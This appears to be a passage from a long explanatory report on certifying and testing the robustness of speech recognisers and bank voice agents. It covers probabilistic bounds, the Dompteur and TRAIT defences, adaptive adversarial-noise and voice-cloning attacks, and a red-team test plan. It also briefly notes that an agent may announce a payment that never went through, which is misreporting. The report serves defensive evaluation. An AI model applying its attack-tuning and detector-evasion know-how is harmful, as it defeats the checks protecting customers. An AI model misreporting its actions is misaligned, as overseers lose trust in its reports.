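Nobody can test every variation, so the average has to come from a sample. The program draws k batches of n variations, calculates the average for each batch, takes the largest and divides it by a safety factor δ, usually 0.9:

A = max(Y₁, …, Yₖ) ÷ δ

A could still be too low if every batch happened to miss difficult variations. The probability of this is at most

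(1 ÷ (1 + n × (1 − δ)² ÷ c²))^k

where c measures how much the exponential quantity varies, as its standard deviation divided by its average. With 20 batches of 1,000 variations, the limit is about 10⁻²¹ if c is 1 but about 0.1% if c is 5. The program also has to estimate c from the sample. Kushnir and colleagues usually set the total risk of a false bound, from both steps, at one in a million.

That figure is too optimistic, because a sample can miss rare failures. Suppose a detector is confidently right except on one variation in 20,000, where it is completely wrong. A sample of 20,000 variations has a 37% chance of containing no failures. The scores would then barely vary, and the program would report an error rate far below one in 100,000, when the real rate is five in 100,000. The formula for estimating c is also an approximation that, as Kushnir and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't work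 when c is large. Finally, the program chooses s after examining the sample, which the error formula doesn't account for.

Simple counting avoids these problems. If a detector makes no errors on 20,000 random variations, its error rate is below about 0.07%, with a one-in-a-million risk that this bound is wrong. Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021) argue in *CC-Cert*, which PV-VASM builds on, that the Chernoff method gives stronger bounds from fewer samples because it uses the scores as well as the number of errors. This is true only if the behaviour of rare failures can be inferred from the sampled scores.

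### Good results for filters, poor ones for new voices

Kushnir and colleagues tested a widely used type of detector on 300 recordings that it had classified correctly, half genuine and half synthetic. The table shows how many had a certified error rate below 0.1%. At that threshold, counting also supports the results based on 20,000 variations, because a single error in a batch of 1,000 would have pushed A above 0.1%.

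| Random change | Recordings certified |
|---|---|
| Volume, −10 to +10 dB | 98.7% |
| Low-pass filter, cutoff at 2.5–3 kHz | 98.3% |
| Volume, −10 to +20 dB | 89.3% |
| High-pass filter, cutoff at 0.5–1 kHz | 86.7% |
| Speed, 0.75 to 1.35 times normal | 82.3% |
| Pitch, up to 6 semitones either way | 61.3% |
| Volume, low-pass filter and added noise together | 59.0% |
| Background noise, SNR of 15–30 dB | 35.3% |
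| Room echo | 8.3% |

The range of settings matters as much as the type of change. For filters that keep only a band of frequencies, the share was 0.3% with a wide range of settings and 95.3% with a narrower one. The low-pass result is encouraging for phone calls because the filter removes more high frequencies than an ordinary phone line or the filters used to train the detector do.

A low percentage doesn't necessarily mean the detector failed often. The noise test used only 6,000 variations per recording, which made the required confidence harder to reach. Kushnir and colleagues acknowledge that it can be difficult to tell whether a low percentage comes from a weak detector or an overly cautious bound.

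Text-to-speech has no original recording to vary, so the researchers synthesised many sentences with each generator and bounded the share that the detector would accept as genuine. They then fine-tuned the detector on 10% of the clips from a generator and repeated the test on the rest.

| Speech generator | Bound before fine-tuning | Bound after |
|---|---|---|
| Vosk | 13.5% | 6.9% |
| Finevoice | 14.5% | 7.2% |
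| ElevenLabs | 33.1% | 20.0% |
| F5 | 40.2% | 23.2% |
| Silero | 50.3% | 5.8% |
| CosyVoice | 52.4% | 26.6% |

These are upper limits, and comparing them across generators isn't fair because the researchers had fewer clips for Silero, ElevenLabs and Finevoice and set δ to 0.5 for them, which doubles the estimate. After fine-tuning, only the F5 result meets the stated one-in-a-million risk. For ElevenLabs, the method's error probability was about 0.4%, still low enough for the bound to be informative.

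Fine-tuning helps, but it also means that the generator is no longer new to the detector. In the voice cloning results, the average bound was much lower for XTTSv2, which had contributed some of the detector's original training data, than for F5. Fine-tuning reduced it from 1.5% to 0.8% for XTTSv2 and from 42% to 35% for F5. A bank therefore can't assume that a good result on one cloning system will apply to another.

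### An attacker doesn't have to sample at random

These bounds all assume that the variations come from the same distribution as those in the test. An attacker can keep trying variations until one works, as Best-of-N jailbreaking does, and can then reuse it. SMACK makes 1,157 queries on average. With that many independent tries and an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹¹⁵⁷ ≈ 69%. To keep that chance below 1%, the error rate would have to be below about one in 115,000. Showing this with 95% confidence by counting errors would take roughly 345,000 variations without an error.

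A guided search can succeed much more often than random tries. Suppose a detector fails only when someone raises the pitch of a voice by 5 to 5.012 semitones. This band is 0.1% of the range from −6 to +6, so the average error rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who knows about the band succeeds every time. Smoothing would probably remove this weakness, because most of the copies would fall outside the band and the majority vote would be correct. PV-VASM leaves the detector unchanged, so the weakness remains.

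Pautov and colleagues' results on images include failures of this kind. They certified some images as having an error rate below one in ten billion, based on 6,000 random versions of each. In two experiments that combined changes of size and brightness, more images received this certificate than survived a search over a fixed grid of settings, so at least three certified images must have failed the search. Pautov and colleagues state that their work doesn't address the worst case. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, consider probabilistic guarantees less desirable for security because they don't establish that the answer always stays the same.

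### When a limit on tries helps

A probabilistic bound can still be useful if the attacker gets few tries. If each try has at most a probability ε of success, then

chance of at least one success in N tries ≤ N × ε

The chance that at least one try succeeds is at most the error rate times the number of tries, even if the tries aren't independent. Maria's bank locks an account after three failed calls, so an error rate of 0.1% would give a fraudster at most a 0.3% chance of getting a cloned voice past the detector. With a 20% error rate, the limit would be 60%, so the bound on the error rate for a single call has to be low.

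The bank also has to count every try, including any the fraudster makes beforehand on a copy of the detector. A limit on tries per account is too weak against a fraudster who targets many. Three calls to each of 1,000 accounts amount to 3,000 tries, which raises the chance of at least one success to 95%.

Finally, the attacker's variations must not be much more dangerous than those in the test. Suppose a fraudster's method makes no variation more than K times as likely as it was in the test. The error rate per call is then at most K × ε. If K is 50 and ε is 0.1%, each call has up to a 5% chance of success, and three calls have up to a 15% chance. For an attacker who knows exactly which variation fails, K has no useful limit. The same problem arises if the attacker can choose the starting recording, because even the best row of the table leaves about 1% of recordings without a certificate.

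These conditions are easier to meet when there is no attacker. If Maria calls with a cold, she isn't searching for a voice that the system will misjudge, so the bank needs to know an average error rate. The test should then use variations that resemble those in real customers' voices. Volumes or pitches drawn evenly from a range may not resemble them.

### Can a generative model define "natural"?

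A worst-case guarantee needs a precisely defined set of inputs, and a probabilistic one needs a precisely defined distribution, but "sounds natural" defines neither. Limits on average pitch and speed leave out most of what makes speech sound normal, such as where speakers pause and which words they stress, and they allow combinations that nobody would use. No one can therefore certify a recogniser against all natural-sounding speech, or even calculate what share of it the recogniser gets wrong.

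Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, suggest learning the set from examples. They train a generator g on pairs, each consisting of an original and a real variation of it. The set then contains everything the generator can produce from a limited range of settings z:

S(x) = all g(z, x) with ‖z‖ ≤ ε

For speech, a pair of recordings could be the same person saying a sentence calmly and then in a hurry. Wong and Kolter propose checking on new examples that the learned set of variations contains a close match for each real variation, and that random draws from the set make the real variations likely. They tested this on images, including photographs of rooms under different lighting, and acknowledge that a learned set is less rigorous than a mathematically defined one. Neither check rules out unnatural outputs, so listeners would still have to judge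 samples from the set.

Yuan and colleagues certify models against changes along a single direction in a generator's settings. In a face recognition test, they calculated that between 60.3% and 69.7% of the images produced by changing the eyes would leave the model's answer unchanged. They say the method would extend easily to audio but didn't try it. One direction might take a voice from calm to angry, but a certificate for it wouldn't cover a voice that also speeds up.

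Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, point out that such generators need a lot of training data for each kind of variation. They instead specify the change in words. For one photograph of gyoza dumplings, the model's answer was guaranteed to stay "gyoza" until the picture's numerical description had moved 77% of the way towards "triangular", after which it became "samosa". The guarantee covers only the description inside the model, and a real photograph of triangular gyoza might have a different description.

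The newest attempt, *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, November 2026), doesn't need a generator. Its method finds the 500 training images most similar to an input and adds noise mainly in the directions in which those images differ. On a test of whether a person is smiling, it certified the correct answer for 92% of images, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing at the same noise setting. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the same setting doesn't produce the same amount of noise in both methods.

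The certified changes are also small. If one unit is the typical variation in a given direction, each of the 500 similar images lies about 22 units from their average, while the certificate covers changes of at most 0.75 units. It covers small changes in realistic directions, but not the whole difference between two real faces. The method also assumes that similar inputs are numerically close, which is often false for waveforms, so it would probably have to work on speech features instead. Shamsaie and Modarressi similarly shape the noise in their voice model to match the variation in its audio encoder's output. This raised the share of certified decisions by up to ten percentage points, but they were trying to resist masked noise.

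A speech generator could still provide a useful test set. For example, a certificate could cover a range of prosody settings for SMACK's synthesiser. Listeners could judge how natural the resulting speech sounds, and researchers could compare it with recordings of real callers to find variation that the range leaves out. But the guarantee would apply only to speech that this synthesiser can produce, and an attacker could use a different synthesiser or their own voice.

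## How should a voice agent be tested, and what should a robustness claim say?

No certificate covers every natural way of speaking, and none would stop a fraudster from talking an agent into making a payment. A bank therefore has to rely on defences that it can test but can't prove effective. Each defence relies on an assumption about the attacker and may do nothing if that assumption is wrong.

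### Dompteur: making attacks audible

Hidden noise works partly because recognisers use sounds that people can't hear. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, removed those sounds. They didn't expect to stop every attack, but they wanted any attack that still worked to be loud enough for a listener to notice. At each moment n and frequency k, their program keeps the sound only if

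S(n,k) > H(n,k) + Φ

S is the strength of the sound, H is the estimated hearing threshold, and Φ is an adjustable margin. With a margin of 0 dB, the program removes only what people supposedly can't hear. A larger margin also removes faint sounds that they can hear. A second filter removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz.

An ordinary copy of the speech recogniser Kaldi had a word error rate of 5.9%. The rate rose to 8.7% when the researchers filtered its input, so it had been using some of the inaudible sound. A copy they retrained on filtered speech, with a margin of 0 dB, had an error rate of 6.1%.

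They then attacked Dompteur with full knowledge of both filters. They tried to make it transcribe 50 recordings as the same false sentence, with no limit on how loud the noise could be.

| Recogniser | Successful attacks | Average SNR of the successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, masked noise | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, margin of 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, margin of 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
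| Dompteur, margin of 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, margin of 14 dB | 0 of 50 | – |

Removing only inaudible sound made the attacks louder but didn't stop any of them. The strongest results came from removing audible sound as well, which raised the error rate on ordinary speech to 7.8% at a margin of 14 dB. The paper's headline figure, an average of 24.33 dB of added noise, is the difference between ordinary Kaldi and Kaldi with a 12 dB margin, so it depends on the two attacks that worked at that margin. At a margin of 0 dB, the difference is only about 5 dB.

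Eisenhofer and colleagues also asked 355 people to rate the sound quality of different versions of the same recordings. The ratings differed greatly, and the researchers conclude that listeners can easily hear attacks on Dompteur. Their overall statistical test is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it included the clean recording and a deliberately degraded one, whose ratings would differ greatly anyway.

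Dompteur therefore helps Maria in her living room, where she would probably notice noise this loud, but it doesn't protect the bank's agent from a fraudster on the phone. The phone line's narrow frequency range doesn't solve that problem either. In a separate test without the hearing filter, the researchers limited Kaldi to 300–3,000 Hz, slightly less than a phone line carries. The attack still worked on 11 of 20 recordings, compared with 18 of 20 with a range up to 7,000 Hz.

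### TRAIT: comparing snapshots from training

Natural-sounding speech passes through Dompteur's filters because people can hear it. TRAIT, the detector presented in *From Pixels to Trajectory*, instead uses snapshots of the model, which developers can save after each pass through the training data. It runs a new input through every snapshot and measures how far each output is from the final model's. With 70 snapshots, it gets 69 distances, which tend to follow a different pattern for attacks than for ordinary inputs.

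A small network compresses these numbers, and a Fourier transform shows how they rise and fall during training. A classifier then checks whether the result looks like one from an ordinary input. It learns only from ordinary examples, so the developers don't need to know what attacks look like. They choose in advance what share of ordinary inputs the classifier may wrongly reject.

With false rejections set at 1%, TRAIT caught 95.7% of the SMACK recordings that fooled DeepSpeech 2, whereas an earlier detector did little better than guessing on SMACK. Allowing 5% false rejections raised the detection rate by only one percentage point. This suggests that speech can sound ordinary and still leave traces of an attack inside the model. However, all SMACK recordings come from a speech generator, and the researchers don't report how often TRAIT rejects harmless speech from the same generator. The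 detection rate may therefore partly reflect how well TRAIT detects synthetic speech.

A bank that rents a recogniser or downloads a finished model usually won't have the snapshots. It could save some while adapting a public model to its own calls. The researchers tried this with a text model, saving only the small part they had trained. The snapshots added about 5% to the storage, and TRAIT caught more than 98% of two kinds of attack. They didn't try it on speech.

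### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence often looks perfect against attacks designed before it existed. When Eisenhofer and colleagues ran the original masked attack against Dompteur, it never worked, because Dompteur's filter removed the sounds in which the attack hides its noise. After they included the filter in the attacker's calculations, the attack worked on all 50 recordings at a margin of 0 dB. The best detector of AudioHijack also became less effective when the attack was adapted to it.

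A test can also overstate a defence's strength if the attack is badly tuned. Eisenhofer and colleagues ran their attack with four step sizes, which set how much the program changes the sound in each round. At a margin of 9 dB, the attack succeeded on 4 of 50 recordings with the smallest steps and 23 with the largest. Taking the best result across step sizes for each recording gave 27 successes. A tester who used only the smallest steps would have reported a success rate of 8% instead of 54%.

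TRAIT's designers tested an informed attacker only on an image classifier. They gave the attacker every snapshot and had the program minimise

attack loss + λ × difference between the attack's pattern and the original image's pattern

The second term penalises the differences that TRAIT looks for, and λ sets its weight. When the researchers required a close match, only 3.3% of attempts fooled the classifier, compared with 76% under a looser requirement. TRAIT caught 95.2% of those that did. This is encouraging, but they built the attack on a fast method that normally changes an input in a single step, and a longer search might do better. The attacker could also aim directly for a normal detector score, without matching the original image.

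Nobody appears to have run such a test on TRAIT with speech. Even without adapting, a SMACK attacker could make more recordings until TRAIT missed one. TRAIT missed 4.3% of the successful recordings, or about one in 23. If the misses are independent and each successful recording takes 1,157 queries, getting one past TRAIT would take about 27,000 queries on average. An attacker could feasibly run that many on their own copy of the system, but not on the bank's phone line.

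### Safeguards that don't depend on the sound

An attack on the bank matters when money leaves an account or private information gets out. Safeguards that act at that point work the same way whether the attacker uses hidden noise, a cloned voice or persuasion.

If the separate approval screen for payments is in the bank's app, it also verifies the customer's identity outside the voice channel, because a fraudster would need Maria's unlocked phone as well as her voice. It also helps when Maria has a cold, since the bank no longer has to rely on how she sounds. But a scammer may still persuade her to approve a payment. Customers who don't have a smartphone or can't see the screen need another method, such as a call from staff to a number the bank already has.

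Limiting the agent's tools reduces the damage when everything else fails, but it inconveniences customers whose requests are unusual and genuine. If Maria urgently needs to send £900, she has to wait for a member of staff because of the £500 cap.

Limits on tries can hurt customers too. A stranger who knows Maria's account details could lock her out by failing three calls on purpose. The limits are also hardest on people whose voices the verifier often rejects. Suppose it wrongly rejects 2% of a typical customer's calls but 20% of calls from a customer with a speech impairment. If the errors are independent, the chance of three wrong rejections in a row is 1 in 125,000 for the typical customer and 1 in 125 for the other. The real gap could differ, because whatever causes one rejection may well cause the next.

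Some commercial voice products already combine several safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes those for two voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. Software checks both sides of the conversation as it happens and can interrupt the model or end the call. At launch, the models had little access to tools of their own and couldn't run code. OpenAI can also degrade the service for users who repeatedly abuse it. OpenAI designed these measures mainly to prevent harmful answers, so a bank using the models would still have to add its own controls on payments.

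### False alarms

Safeguards that depend on the sound can cut off honest callers. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes software that ends a conversation if the model starts speaking in an unapproved voice. OpenAI acknowledged that the software disconnected more non-English conversations than necessary.

A detector such as TRAIT could reject speech from customers with a strong accent or a speech impairment more often than speech from other customers. Its designers train it only on ordinary examples that the model handles correctly. If a recogniser often misunderstands these customers, few of their recordings will be among those examples.

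A detector with a low error rate per sentence can still raise false alarms in many calls. If it wrongly rejects 1% of sentences and a customer says 20, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%, assuming independent errors. At 3% per sentence, which is possible for a group of customers the detector handles badly, the chance is about 46%. An alarm should therefore trigger an extra check before a payment, not end the call.

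### A test plan for Maria's bank

The bank should begin by writing down who might attack and what harm it wants to prevent. The harm should be an event testers can count, such as a caller other than Maria making the agent send money from her account. "The agent misunderstands the caller" is too vague. The bank should also decide in advance how rare the harm has to be, because that determines how many attempts the test needs. If no attack succeeds in 299 independent attempts, the bank can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 attempts without a success.

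The bank should next test how the agent handles ordinary variation, with no attacker. It needs recordings of consenting customers, including people with different accents, stammers, speech impairments and colds, on speakerphones and bad lines. Synthetic speech can add more cases, but OpenAI warned in the GPT-4o system card that such speech may not capture intonation, background noise or people talking over each other. The bank should report results for each group, because an average can hide a high failure rate in a small group. If the agent fails 1% of the time for 95% of callers and 20% of the time for the rest, the average is only about 2%. Where a program can generate the variations, a probabilistic method such as PV-VASM can bound how often the agent's voice checks fail.

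After that, testers should search for natural speech that causes harm. A program can vary the pace, pitch and emotion of a cloned voice and keep the versions that bring the agent closest to making a payment. Testers should also try the same number of random variations, to check whether the search does better than chance. Human callers should try too, since they were better than GPT-4o at bypassing authentication in the *Aegis* tests. Testers then need to replay each successful recording on new calls, because some jailbreaks work once and rarely again. If the attack has to get past a human listener, testers should also play the recordings to people who don't expect an attack.

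Next, the testers should try calculated noise. They should have a copy of the model, know every defence, and account for the defences and a simulated phone line when they calculate the noise. They should first check that the attack works on an undefended model with a direct digital feed, because an attack that fails there can't show that a defence works. Then they should play the noise over real calls to a test version of the bank's phone system. To test the attack in Maria's living room, they should also play it through a loudspeaker and a handset.

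The main result of all these tests should be the number of harmful actions the agent takes. A transcript with 40% of its words wrong does no harm if the agent asks the caller to repeat the request, but a single wrong word can turn a £15 payment into a £50 one. Testers should read the record of what the agent's tools did, because an agent may announce a payment that never went through, or make one without mentioning it. They should also count how many genuine requests the agent completes, since an agent that refuses everything would pass every security test.

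It helps to test each safeguard separately as well as the complete system. Suppose 20% of attacks pass the voice check, 30% of those get the agent to prepare a payment, and 5% of those get past the approval screen. The overall success rate is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.3%. This calculation works only if each rate is measured on attacks that passed the earlier stages. Separate tests with different attackers could give a misleading overall rate, because a caller who is good at getting past one check may also be good at getting past the next.

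### What developers and NIST report

OpenAI's published tests of voice models cover parts of this plan. In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI reported "anecdotal evidence" that poor audio quality, background noise and echo made the model's safety behaviour less reliable. Interrupting the model while it was speaking had a similar effect. The card gives no success rates for any of these.

With ordinary synthetic speech, OpenAI's model avoided unsafe content in 93% of tests, compared with 95% of the same tests in text. OpenAI also compared its three official voices with 27 voices of English speakers from many countries. The model did slightly but not significantly worse on general tasks with the more varied voices, and its refusals didn't change overall. OpenAI describes the speakers by country and gender, so the results don't show how well the model serves people with speech impairments.

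The July 2026 GPT-Live card lists "audio-specific perturbations" among the attacks that internal and external testers tried. They tested the models without the system-level safeguards, first as a baseline and then in two more rounds as OpenAI improved the models. OpenAI states that the later rounds confirmed its fixes. But the card doesn't specify the perturbations, the number of tries or how often the attacks worked, so a bank can't tell whether the tests covered its own phone line or attackers. The card also reports no results for interruptions, although these models are designed to listen while they speak.

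Most of the card's figures concern disallowed content. For one set of tests, OpenAI used recordings from people who had agreed to share them. It says it transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and then evaluated it. If the model received only the transcript, these tests couldn't detect an effect of tone. Another set clearly used audio as input, but OpenAI synthesized the speech.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* announced that developers could use the larger model in their own products, including over the phone, and have it pass actions to other models and tools. A bank that connected the model to payments would have a new system that the tests in the July card didn't cover. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a separate card for GPT-Live-1.1.

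NIST doesn't appear to have published a report specifically on audio robustness. The bank can take terms for its threat model from NIST's taxonomy (NIST, 2025), but the taxonomy isn't a test procedure for phone agents. In the report on ARIA, a pilot project for evaluating AI systems, NIST lists two relevant methods as still in development, one for assessing robustness across a wider range of contexts and one for tracking measurement uncertainty.

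Public competitions may be a better model for the search stages of the plan. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), discusses a competition in which members of the public attacked AI agents. The competition focused on the risk that agents read hostile material in sources such as emails and websites. A similar competition with phone calls would bring in more kinds of speech and more ideas than a small team of testers could.

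### A robustness claim for the bank's agent

Testers should use the results to make a claim that customers, regulators or another testing team can check. The example in the table uses invented results for an agent with app approval.

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| System | The current version of the agent, with its voice check, £500 cap and approval of each payment in the bank's app |
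| Attacker | A caller with recordings of the customer's voice, her personal details and a copy of the agent's model, but without her phone |
| Allowed changes | Live or cloned speech with any words, pace, pitch, accent or emotion, and added noise of any kind or volume |
| Channel | Real mobile and landline calls to a test copy of the bank's phone system |
| Tries | Unlimited practice on the attacker's own copy, then up to three calls to each account |
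| Outcome | The attack succeeds if an unauthorised payment leaves the account |
| Result and confidence | Five testers searched for six weeks. Their strongest attack failed on all 3,000 test accounts, so its success rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. |
| Effect on customers | The agent sends 1% of genuine callers to staff, and 4% of callers with speech impairments |
| Exclusions | Stolen phones, customers whom a scammer persuades to approve a payment, sounds played in the customer's room, disclosure of private information, and attacks the testers didn't find |

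The 95% confidence applies only to the strongest attack the testers found, and only if the 3,000 results are independent. They could choose that attack by comparing how far each one gets with the approval screen switched off, but they must then measure its success on accounts they didn't use in the search. The claim also covers only the risk per account, not the total risk from a fraudster who attacks many.

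A claim that the agent is "robust to ε = 0.01" would leave out most of what a reader needs to know. It might mean that changing each audio sample by at most 0.01 never changes the transcript. The reader wouldn't know the scale of the recording, which Park and colleagues' reporting contract would require, or whether the sound had passed through a phone line. The claim could be true even if callers could get the agent to send them money by sounding desperate. If small noise garbles the transcript but the approval screen stops every wrong payment, the claim could be false even though the agent is safe.

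If the bank has a certificate for one component, such as the part that distinguishes "yes" from "no", it can add this to its fuller claim. It should name the component and give the limit in decibels, so that nobody mistakes the certificate for a guarantee about the whole call.

The bank also has to put a date on the claim and repeat the tests when something important changes. A new model may follow instructions that the old one misheard, and a new payment tool may allow harm that the testers never measured. Even raising the £500 cap calls for a new test, because a larger payoff makes it worthwhile for attackers to search longer.
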